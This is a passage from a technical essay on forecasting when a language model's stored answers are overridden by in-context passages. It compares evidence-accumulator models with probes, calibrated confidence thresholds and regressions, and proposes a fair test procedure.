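| Test questions | Probe | Question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
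| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the probe in five of the six models, but the probe did better on most of the unfamiliar questions. A comparison on familiar questions alone would therefore have favored the classifier, which transfers less well. About 160 labeled questions were enough for the probe to perform robustly, but it was close to useless on the school mathematics problems, which require several steps of reasoning.

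None of these questions came with a misleading passage, so the probe measured how likely the model was to be right by itself. That estimate should still help predict overrides if uncertain answers are easier to displace, but a developer would have to test this separately.

The classifiers in *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) come closest to using the path across layers. The researchers used the logit lens and the tuned lens to calculate, at each layer, how uncertain the prediction was and how highly it ranked the token the model eventually produced. From these measurements, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, predicted whether the answer was correct.

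On TriviaQA, the logit-lens version was right more than 75 percent of the time on average, ranging from 73 to 78 percent across six models. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 57 to 74 percent of the time. The gain over this baseline was 19 percentage points for Llama 2 13B but only 4 for Gemma 2 9B. The classifier also used the tokens of the generated answer, so it checks an answer after the model has produced it.

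Uncertainty at the final layer was among the most important inputs. But a classifier that used only the earlier layers did better than one that used only the final layer, so the path through the layers contains extra information. An accumulator model would express the same information in a few parameters with fixed meanings, such as drift and inhibition. If it predicts errors no better than a random forest, these parameters may still help explain the path, but they don't improve error prediction.

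### Accumulation loses to a confidence threshold in a quiz

Some quiz questions reveal one clue at a time, and players gain by answering early but lose points if they are wrong. *GRACE* (2025) is a set of such questions with a simple stopping rule for language models. Researchers prompt a model with all the clues so far and let it answer as soon as its confidence in its best guess exceeds a threshold.

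*Calibrated Confidence Is Hard to Beat*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested whether accumulation improves on this. GPT-4o answered 150 questions that people had written to be difficult for machines. A rule that accumulated the agreement between repeated answers, as in a drift diffusion model, scored 7.41 points on average. A rule designed to earn points at the highest possible rate scored 6.87, and one that took contradictions between clues into account scored 6.32. Answering as soon as the model's stated confidence passed a threshold scored 9.84.

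The model's stated confidence was better calibrated than the accumulated agreement between its answers, with an average gap from actual accuracy of 0.051 compared with 0.142. Repeated answers often agreed early on a plausible but wrong name, so more samples only raised the accumulator's confidence score for that name.

This is good evidence against adding an accumulator to a model like GPT-4o to decide when it should answer, but much weaker evidence against accumulation as a description of how the model selects answers. The winning rule, a threshold on a calibrated probability, is close to the sequential probability ratio test because it is also a threshold on the log-odds. If the model has already combined the clues, an external accumulator can count the early ones twice. For example, if the log-odds start at 0 and each of two clues adds 1, the model's log-odds are 1 after the first clue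 and 2 after the second, but a rule that adds these totals reaches 3.

The experiment did not examine GPT-4o's internals or test clues that conflicted with a stored answer, so it didn't test whether accumulation explains overrides. It does add another strong baseline, since any forecast should be compared with the model's own confidence where that is well calibrated. Good calibration can't be assumed, because stated confidence did poorly on several question sets in *No Answer Needed*.

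*Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (2026) reports that lower answer thresholds in a quiz system produced more early answers but also more mistakes and a lower expected score. An accumulator with thresholds behaves the same way, but so does any rule that answers once a score is high enough.

### Unused evidence and biased answers

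An accumulator model might be more useful for diagnosing failures than for forecasting them, because it separates a weak response to evidence from an existing bias. Researchers can also separate the two without fitting an accumulator model. Xia (2026) compares a language model's answers under four conditions: no evidence, only the relevant evidence, the evidence inside a long document, and evidence retrieved by a search system. If the language model succeeds with the isolated evidence but fails with the long document, it probably didn't find or use the evidence there. Xia presents this comparison as a measure of behavior and does not claim that it identifies the computation behind an answer.

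In *When Long Contexts Break Logic*, Sainath also subtracts the answer bias. Three open models answered yes-or-no questions about premises surrounded by irrelevant text. They were also given a control prompt of the same length and format, but without the content of the evidence. The difference between the margins on the two prompts estimates how much the evidence contributed.

Suppose the correct answer is "yes", but "no" leads by 0.5. Two different errors could produce this margin. If "no" leads by 2 in the control prompt, the evidence has moved the margin by 1.5 toward "yes", and a bias toward "no" is responsible for the error. In accumulator terms, this bias comes from the starting point or a constant bias in the drift. If "no" also leads by 0.5 in the control prompt, the model has not used the evidence, which corresponds to a lack of drift toward the right answer.

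Many apparent failures of logic turned out to be biases of this kind. Moving the cutoff between "yes" and "no" raised accuracy to between 83 and 93 percent on several types of inference. But the correction needed depended on whether the evidence was at the beginning, middle or end of the prompt, or spread throughout it. A bias estimated from one arrangement may therefore give bad forecasts for another.

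Sainath also found that the evidence had almost no influence on the decision in early layers, but that its influence rose sharply in late ones. This fits late integration better than a steady drift throughout the network.

### A fair test

A test of whether accumulation helps to forecast overrides could go as follows:

1. Ask each question without a passage and record the stored answer's lead over the answer that the passage will later propose.
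2. Measure each passage's strength separately. Researchers could rewrite it to concern an invented state, for which the model has no stored answer, and record how far it moves the margin.
3. Fit the accumulator model to some of the questions and passages. One constant converts the stored lead into a starting point, another converts the passage's strength into drift, and a third sets the inhibition. The fit has to include margins from intermediate layers, because final answers alone cannot separate a starting point from drift.
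4. Freeze the constants and record the predictions before running any new prompts.
5. Predict override rates for stronger passages, for a new domain and for a new model. In each case, the researchers may measure stored leads and passage strengths but may not look at any overrides.
6. Give the same information to a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of an override from a weighted sum of the stored lead and the passage's strength. Also compare the forecasts with those from a regression that uses only the stored lead, from a probe, and from the average override rate in the earlier tests.
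7. Score all the forecasts by log loss and calibration.

Bigelow and colleagues used a similar procedure to predict responses at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. The test here is harder because it also changes the domain and the model. Kawada and Kellis found that models of the same size could have different prior weights in the same domain, so constants from one model may not work for another. If researchers use a small set of results from the new model to recalibrate, they should give every method the same set.

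The probe should be treated separately because it reads the model's state on a prompt that already contains the passage, which the other methods are not given. Comparing it with them is therefore fair for warnings, but it has an advantage in forecasts. If researchers can write the new prompts and run the model on them, they can count the overrides directly. A forecast is useful when this would be too expensive or dangerous, or when the prompts don't exist yet.

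Log loss, which the letter-counting study also used, penalizes confident errors heavily. A forecast of 80 percent gives a loss of 0.22 if the override occurs and 1.61 if it doesn't. If the forecasts are calibrated, about 160 of 200 prompts with that forecast will produce overrides. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration. Halving all of a probe's probabilities would halve the number of overrides it predicts but leave its AUROC unchanged.

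### When the accumulator and the regression make the same forecast

The simplest accumulator model would have little chance of winning. In the deadline version, with a starting point proportional to the stored lead and a drift proportional to the passage's strength, the formula for a fixed number of layers reduces to

P(override) = Φ(A × passage strength − B × stored lead)

where A and B are constants. Statisticians call this a probit regression. Once rescaled, its curve never differs from that of a logistic regression by more than about one percentage point. The two would make nearly the same forecasts, so a good score would not be evidence for accumulation.

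Inhibition changes this. Suppose each unit of passage strength adds 2 to Chicago's margin and also removes 20 percent of Springfield's stored lead:

final margin = 2 × strength − stored lead × (1 − 0.2 × strength)

The table shows this model's margins for Chicago next to those from a straight-line regression fitted to the first four cases:

| Stored lead | Passage strength | With inhibition | Regression |
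|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 1 | −4.4 | −4.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 2 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| 12 | 3 | 1.2 | −0.9 |

The accumulator and the regression predict the same winning answer in the first four cases. For a very well-known fact and a stronger passage than any used in the fit, the accumulator predicts an override and the regression does not. In terms of the prior-weight law, inhibition makes the weight fall from 0.8 to 0.6 to 0.4 as the passage gets stronger.

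A regression could match these forecasts if it included the product of the stored lead and the passage's strength, so the test should include that version too. The accumulator would still have one advantage, which is that researchers can use it to estimate inhibition from the margins at intermediate layers, even when few of the weaker passages produce overrides.

The evidence against the accumulator model would be clearest if the regression with the product term had an equal or lower log loss across the new strengths, domains and models. Accumulation would then add nothing to the forecast. The model would also fail if its constants worked only after researchers refitted them for each condition. A good fit would then mean little, because sufficiently flexible race models can fit any choices and response times.

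If the accumulator model made the best forecasts, that would be a reason to use it, but it would not prove that the network accumulates evidence in the same way, because another process could produce the same relationship between stored leads, passage strengths and overrides. Patching experiments would still be needed to check whether inhibition happens where the model predicts.

### Practical limits

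The fit requires margins at intermediate layers. The company that trained the model can record these, but an outside evaluator who sees only the model's text output cannot. The evaluator can estimate final probabilities by asking the same question many times, but this works poorly when the stored answer is strong. If Chicago never appears in 500 answers, its probability could still be as high as about 0.6 percent. Springfield's lead is then at least about 5, but the evaluator cannot tell whether it is 8 or 12. In the example above, that difference changes how strong a passage has to be.

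Answers with several tokens complicate the measurement. If the stored answer is New York and the passage says New Orleans, both may begin with the token "New", so the margin at the first token is zero whichever answer the model favors. Comparing the probabilities of the complete answers solves this for the final margin, but a longer answer has a separate path through the layers for each token, and it isn't obvious how to combine these paths into one accumulator.

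Failures are even harder to forecast when the model reasons at length. The margin before the reasoning may be a poor predictor of the answer after thousands of tokens, and the probe in *No Answer Needed* failed on problems that take several steps. Repeated sampling doesn't need internal measurements, but it takes a lot of computation. For each of 800 combinations of a question and a suggested answer, Guo and colleagues sampled 500 responses without a hint and 500 with each of three kinds of hint. That came to 1.6 million responses each for Qwen and Gemma, even though the questions were multiple-choice and the hints were very short.

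The most serious limit is that deployment can bring kinds of input that the tests lacked. If the company's tests contain only encyclopedia articles, they may reveal little about how the model handles forged tool reports. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that when a model's behavior on common inputs carries little information about its behavior on rare ones, nobody can predict the rare failures from the common inputs alone. This applies to an accumulator as much as to a regression. The paper proposes changing the model instead of the forecaster. Its fine-tuning method repeatedly splits the inputs at random into a small part and a large part, uses the small part to forecast the highest risk scores in the large part, and measures the error, so that training can make the model's worst failures easier to forecast.
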